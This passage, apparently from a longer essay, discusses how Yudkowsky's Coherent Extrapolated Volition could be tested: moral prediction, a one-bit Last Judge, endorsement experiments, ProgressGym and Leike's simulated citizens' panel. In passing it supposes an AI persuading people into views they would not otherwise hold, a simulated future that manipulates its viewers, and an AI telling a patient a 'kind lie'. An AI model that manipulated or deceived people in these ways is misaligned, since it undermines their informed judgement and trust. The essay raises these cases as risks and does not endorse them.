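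### Predicting moral judgements

To answer the objection that a machine could never understand morality, Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that human judgement depends on a hidden power of carbon atoms that silicon lacks. An AI that tried to extrapolate people's wishes would then find that it couldn't predict their moral judgements, and the attempt would "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly". He expected the same outcome if the AI predicted people well and predicted that they wouldn't want a machine to predict them.

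Researchers could run this test today by asking several thousand people about moral cases, holding back some of the answers, and scoring the AI's forecasts of those answers in the same way as forecasts about the electricity letter. If the AI scored poorly, that would be a good reason not to let it extrapolate anyone's preferences.

Yudkowsky gave no pass mark, though, and a lenient one would be easy to reach. An AI given only the way a population divides on each question could score respectably with no information about Fred in particular. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues studied were close to this, since adding 500 answers from a person barely improved their accuracy.

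The test also can't show whether CEV is better or worse than its proposed replacement, a counterfactual model of preference, because both have to predict people's judgements. Passing the test doesn't show that the AI can extrapolate, either.

### Looking at the result before acting on it

Yudkowsky's general safety rule was not to trust any part of an AI until you have seen it do its job better than you could. He therefore considered letting the programmers look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it. He also considered having them appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and send back only a 1 or a 0.

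One difficulty is that a good outcome might look terrible. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. He thinks the abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but that most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He is certain that something about a much better future would horrify us too.

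Arbital illustrates the resulting dilemma with its example of the ancient Greeks. If they look at the outcome, they see a future without glorious deaths in battle and are tempted to overrule it, which defeats the purpose of CEV. If they refuse to look, an unnoticed mistake in their program might turn the world into paperclips. Looking may also be dangerous in itself, because a simulated future could contain things that harm or manipulate viewers' minds.

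Limiting the judge to one bit, "proceed" or "stop", reduces the temptation because the judge cannot ask for changes to the outcome. Arbital adds that the programmers should learn nothing else if the answer is "stop". One way it suggests to ensure this is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge answers "stop", but that would also give the judge a strong reason to answer "proceed".

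A veto of this kind is better at preventing disasters than at showing whether an extrapolation is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 possible outcomes are good and 100 are bad. The judge stops 99 of the bad ones, but also stops 540 of the good ones because they look strange. Only one of the 361 outcomes the judge approves is bad, so approval is reassuring. But only about 15% of the outcomes the judge stops are bad, so a rejection is weak evidence that the extrapolation went wrong.

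Approval is less reassuring if the designers revise and resubmit after each rejection. If each flawed design has a 1% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of twelve gets through is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. This is one reason to take seriously Arbital's warning against needing a dozen attempts.

Arbital also considers using a second extrapolation to judge the first, in case most people, even on reflection, would want a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. The AI would extrapolate the volition of the people who had contributed to the project and use the result to approve or reject the extrapolation of everyone. If that were rejected, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out whatever in people would ignore the welfare of others if it had the power. A second rejection would shut the AI down.

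This could prevent an outcome the contributors would hate. But both extrapolations use the same procedure, so if that procedure corrupts the people it extrapolates, it will probably corrupt the voters too.

### Explaining a conclusion to the person

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". It argues that only experiments on people can resolve many uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias. The most direct test of an idealised preference is to explain the AI's conclusion to people and ask whether they endorse it.

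Yudkowsky's short-distance wishes are the natural ones to test first because they are the easiest to extrapolate. If many people rejected conclusions that the AI had predicted they would accept, it would have extrapolated badly even for these wishes.

Acceptance is harder to interpret, because a good explanation can also persuade people of things they wouldn't otherwise want. Researchers could check for this by dividing the participants at random, then having the AI explain its conclusion to half of them and argue equally hard for the opposite conclusion to the rest. Suppose the AI concludes that the residents of a town would want to ban cars from the centre, and 80% of the first group agree after hearing its explanation. If 75% of the second group oppose the ban after hearing the opposite case, the AI could probably have persuaded most residents of either view. If only 20% of the second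 group oppose it, the first group's agreement is much stronger evidence for the AI's conclusion.

Experimenters could also ask everyone again a month later, after they had talked to other people. These precautions would make the test fairer, but a conclusion might still be easier to argue for because people find it flattering or because it requires nothing of them.

Most of CEV cannot be tested this way. For a medium-distance wish, such as Fred's repudiation of the murder, experimenters could provide the education he would need, but long training in almost any ideology might also convince people. At long distance, Fred could not give informed agreement. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he wanted a comprehensible reason for doing so.

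People might endorse the procedure before anyone runs it, rather than endorsing its conclusion. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* describes a poll of 1,000 people about different ways of deciding what an AI should do. Arbital presents such agreement as a hope, and compares CEV to an arrangement between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but are both willing to let an AI work it out from the evidence. It acknowledges that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

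People may agree to a procedure because they expect incompatible results from it. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* gives the deliberately silly example of religious people from different denominations, who would all be happy to let God settle their moral disputes because each expects God to agree with them.

In a similar case from his essay, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They accept an extrapolation of the whole world because they think everyone would come to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would rather they didn't look at the outcome, because they might interfere if they discovered that everybody ends up an atheist.

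A poll about the procedure measures whether people would let a project go ahead, which is politically useful. But if their support depends on not knowing the procedure's result, it isn't evidence that the result expresses what they want. A better test would be to tell people some of the likely results and see how many still support the procedure.

### Comparing separate extrapolations of one person

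If there is a fact about what Fred would want under CEV's conditions, different teams should be able to find it independently. To test this, we could give several teams the same data about Fred and the same fixed list of questions, and stop them from seeing one another's work. If their answers differed widely, at most one answer to each disputed question could be right, and there might be no right answer. That is a serious possibility, because people's moral judgements can depend on the order in which they consider cases.

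The teams could agree often without having found anything. Suppose two teams each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about Fred, and each answers "yes" to 90 of them. Even if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about

100 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 82

questions. If they actually agree on 85, they have covered only a sixth of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, since (85 − 82)/(100 − 82) is about 0.17. The most informative questions are again those on which at least one team expects Fred to change his mind.

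Even strong agreement on those questions would show only that the teams' methods are consistent. Two teams that used the same language model would probably share its biases. We would need other evidence, such as Fred's own later opinions, to find out whether the teams were right about him.

Disagreement might not trouble Yudkowsky, because he thought that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. The AI could survey the end points to see whether one stood out. If none did, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. Someone who takes this view cannot also claim that CEV describes the one thing Fred really wants, and they need another way to judge whether the place is nice.

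### Forecasting moral change from old texts

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to include moral growth. He thought the AI should look far enough ahead to find the ordinary practices that we would come to regard as crimes, as people came to regard slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Nobody can check such a forecast yet, but researchers can use the views of one past century to predict the views of the next.

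Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this purpose. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents, speeches and other text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model Llama 3 on that century's text. Each of the 18 resulting models stands in for the people of its century.

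The researchers measured a model's values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and condensed the answers into a list of 19 numbers. They compared two models by the *cosine similarity* of their lists, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions and lower otherwise.

In each test, an AI learns the preferences of one century after another. PG-Follow measures how closely the AI matches the century it is currently learning, and PG-Predict measures how closely it matches later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers also influence the models that stand in for people, and the score depends on how closely those models come to resemble later centuries.

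The researchers compared two kinds of method. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, without trying to forecast anything. The other continues the pattern in past preferences and trains the AI on the forecast. If 20% of answers favoured a view in one century and 30% in the next, for example, the simplest forecast for the following century would be 40%. These were the best scores:

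| Test | Highest possible score | Best without forecasting | Best with forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Even on PG-Predict, a method that copied the current century got the best result. But the comparison depended on how the researchers trained the AI. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's preferences, the best forecasting method scored 29.49 on PG-Predict and the best copying method scored 23.25. Qiu and colleagues ran the tests only on the smaller models and describe the results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

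The scores are also hard to interpret. Most of the 19 numbers are likelihoods, which can't be negative, so cosine similarity can be high even for quite different values. A model that chose two principles each 50% of the time would have a similarity of 0.95 with one that chose them 80% and 40% of the time. The main results don't include a score for an AI that had learned nothing about history, so we can't tell how much of the 31.68 such an AI would have achieved.

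Another problem is that the models standing in for people have, according to Qiu and colleagues, a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. All of them started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the thirteenth-century model may contain traces of views that nobody held at the time. More than 99% of the documents are in English, and old books mostly record the opinions of people who could write and get published.

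There is only one human history to test on, and better models would not provide more. Dividing it into centuries gives nine steps, so a rule could fit all of them by luck. Qiu and colleagues also note that a method based on past data may amplify existing moral ideas without producing new ones. Extending trends in the answers to a fixed list of questions can't reveal a moral concern that nobody has thought to ask about, which is the kind of discovery Yudkowsky hoped for.

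An AI that overcame all these problems and predicted each century's morals accurately would have a good model of how moral views change, but we would not know whether the changes were improvements. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, and they did not list in advance which values ought to prevail. Yet PG-Predict gives a higher score to an AI that resembles later centuries, whatever people believed then. If people had become more tolerant of cruelty, an AI that predicted this and became more tolerant too would outscore one that didn't.

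Arbital rejects this standard for CEV, because "not every change is an improvement". In its example, everyone might have accidentally reduced themselves to mindless bliss in a thousand years while trying to modify their own brains. CEV should follow only changes that come from sources such as learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding ourselves better.

An AI's success or failure at predicting the next century's moral changes would neither confirm nor refute CEV, because such changes can come from war, fashion or economic interest as well as from learning and argument. A closer test would have to separate these causes. Historians can sometimes do this, for instance by comparing places that learned of the same discovery at different times. But they would still need a reason to think that people who learned more also became better judges of value.

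Another limitation of PG-Coevolve is that it treats actual history as the measure of success even when the AI changes what people believe. Qiu and colleagues cite research in which people's views shifted after interacting with an opinionated language model. An AI that announced its forecast of future morality might persuade people to adopt that morality, and they could then sincerely endorse it.

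### Simulating a citizens' panel

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023), who was then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, proposed simulating a much shorter kind of moral reflection. He started from the *mini-public*, a small, randomly chosen group of people who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision, much like the participants in a deliberative poll. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI companies face far too many detailed questions about how their systems should behave to convene one for each. Leike estimated that a language model could simulate tens of hours of discussion for a dollar.

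Researchers would collect difficult questions, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. They would pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss some of these questions, give them an AI assistant to look up facts, and record the discussions. Each person would also write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their opinions. The researchers would then train a language model to imitate each participant from this description. Several copies of the model, each with a different background, would discuss a new question, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise would decide the answer.

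Leike saw an early step in this direction in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, a 2022 DeepMind paper by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues. They trained a language model on the preferences of varied groups and, he notes, combined the results using several different rules.

Leike considers three ways to measure success. Researchers could check how well the model predicts the participants' words, but this mostly measures whether it copies their phrasing. They could ask participants how well the model represents their values and how they discuss them. Or they could give the same question to a simulated panel and a real one and compare the decisions, which Leike thinks is closest to what matters but also the most expensive.

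Real panels would not always agree with each other. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a proposal after studying it, and that each member of a 101-person panel decides independently. By chance alone, about 16% of panels would have a majority against the proposal, and two panels would reach different decisions about 26% of the time. A simulation that matched a real panel 74% of the time on such questions would predict its decisions as well as a second real panel would. A much lower rate would be evidence against the simulation.

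Leike thought it would be technically difficult to make simulated participants learn about a topic and change their minds as people do. He also expected the model to reproduce stereotypes from its training data. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' research gave less varied answers than the people they represented, so a panel of such twins might begin with too little disagreement and compromise too easily.

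Leike calls his proposal a concrete step towards CEV, but it is meant to represent the values people have now. Under CEV, the simulated people would have to keep revising their views as they progressed intellectually and morally. Leike would instead wait for real people to change their minds and then record new discussions. This limits moral progress to human speed, but it lets researchers keep checking the simulation against real people, as he recommends, provided they can recruit people with the backgrounds being simulated.

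Researchers could no longer check the simulation against a real panel if they made the simulated participants much cleverer than any real person. Leike regards improving the participants' thinking without changing their values as an important long-term challenge, because people's values tend to change when they become more educated and learn to think critically. A real panel can show whether the simulation represents ordinary people accurately, but not which of the value changes that come with better thinking those people would accept as their own.

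Even a perfect match would not show that the real panel made a good decision. Leike warns that a democratic process can produce an unreasonable result, and that the result depends heavily on the rule for combining opinions. The panel's answer may also depend on when we ask, since participants in the Dallas deliberative poll later moved back toward their original policy views.

In a speech on the transcript site SayIt, the speaker objects that leaving deliberation to digital twins is like sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. If discussing a question makes people wiser or more willing to live with the result, they miss those benefits when an AI predicts their decision instead, even if the prediction is accurate. Growing up farther together has the same problem, because an AI can predict how people would mature without anyone maturing.

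### Keeping the parts that facts can check

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan propose keeping the parts of CEV that we can already test. In their minimum standard, competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how an AI may pursue it. They argue that these are useful for almost any goal, so people who disagree about what to aim for can still agree on them.

They suggest a way to check each one:

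| Requirement | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether forecasts come true as often as the AI's stated probabilities imply |
| Competence | Results chosen in advance, such as whether a patient recovers or a business survives |
| Honesty | Whether the confidence an AI expresses matches the probabilities inside the model |
| Lawfulness | Whether people and institutions apply rules predictably and impersonally |

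Accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, since an AI needs both to work out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". If an AI got its facts wrong, we would have good reason to distrust its extrapolation, even without knowing the right answer to the whole problem. But accurate facts would not be enough, because an AI could forecast the consequences of every law perfectly and still extrapolate Fred's opinion of them badly.

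Honesty and lawfulness are requirements added to CEV. An AI that followed CEV alone might conclude that idealised people would approve of a kind lie, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances so that a patient keeps taking it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie anyway, so the requirement to be honest in their proposal does not come from anyone's extrapolated wishes. Checking whether an AI is honest does not show that honesty should always come first.

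Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that their choice of requirements belongs to a particular tradition, but argue that AI developers have already accepted it in practice and that accuracy, unlike opinions about gender roles, can be checked against something other than a population's preferences. This is a good reason to call the requirements testable, but many testable qualities have little to do with what people value.

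Measuring competence also raises questions of value. Advice about education might increase a student's earnings but reduce their independence, and someone has to decide which result counts. Kazeev and Phan judge the result by the user's own goal, and treat disputes about goals as legitimate disagreements that an AI should not settle. CEV was supposed to help with those disagreements, so their proposal avoids the hardest part of the problem.

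They do recommend one modest form of idealisation, in which an AI learns what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. They doubt it is enough to ask someone, "What would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?", because the person's existing opinions may distort the answer. When we already know the consequences, an experiment like the one with the light bulbs avoids the hypothetical question.
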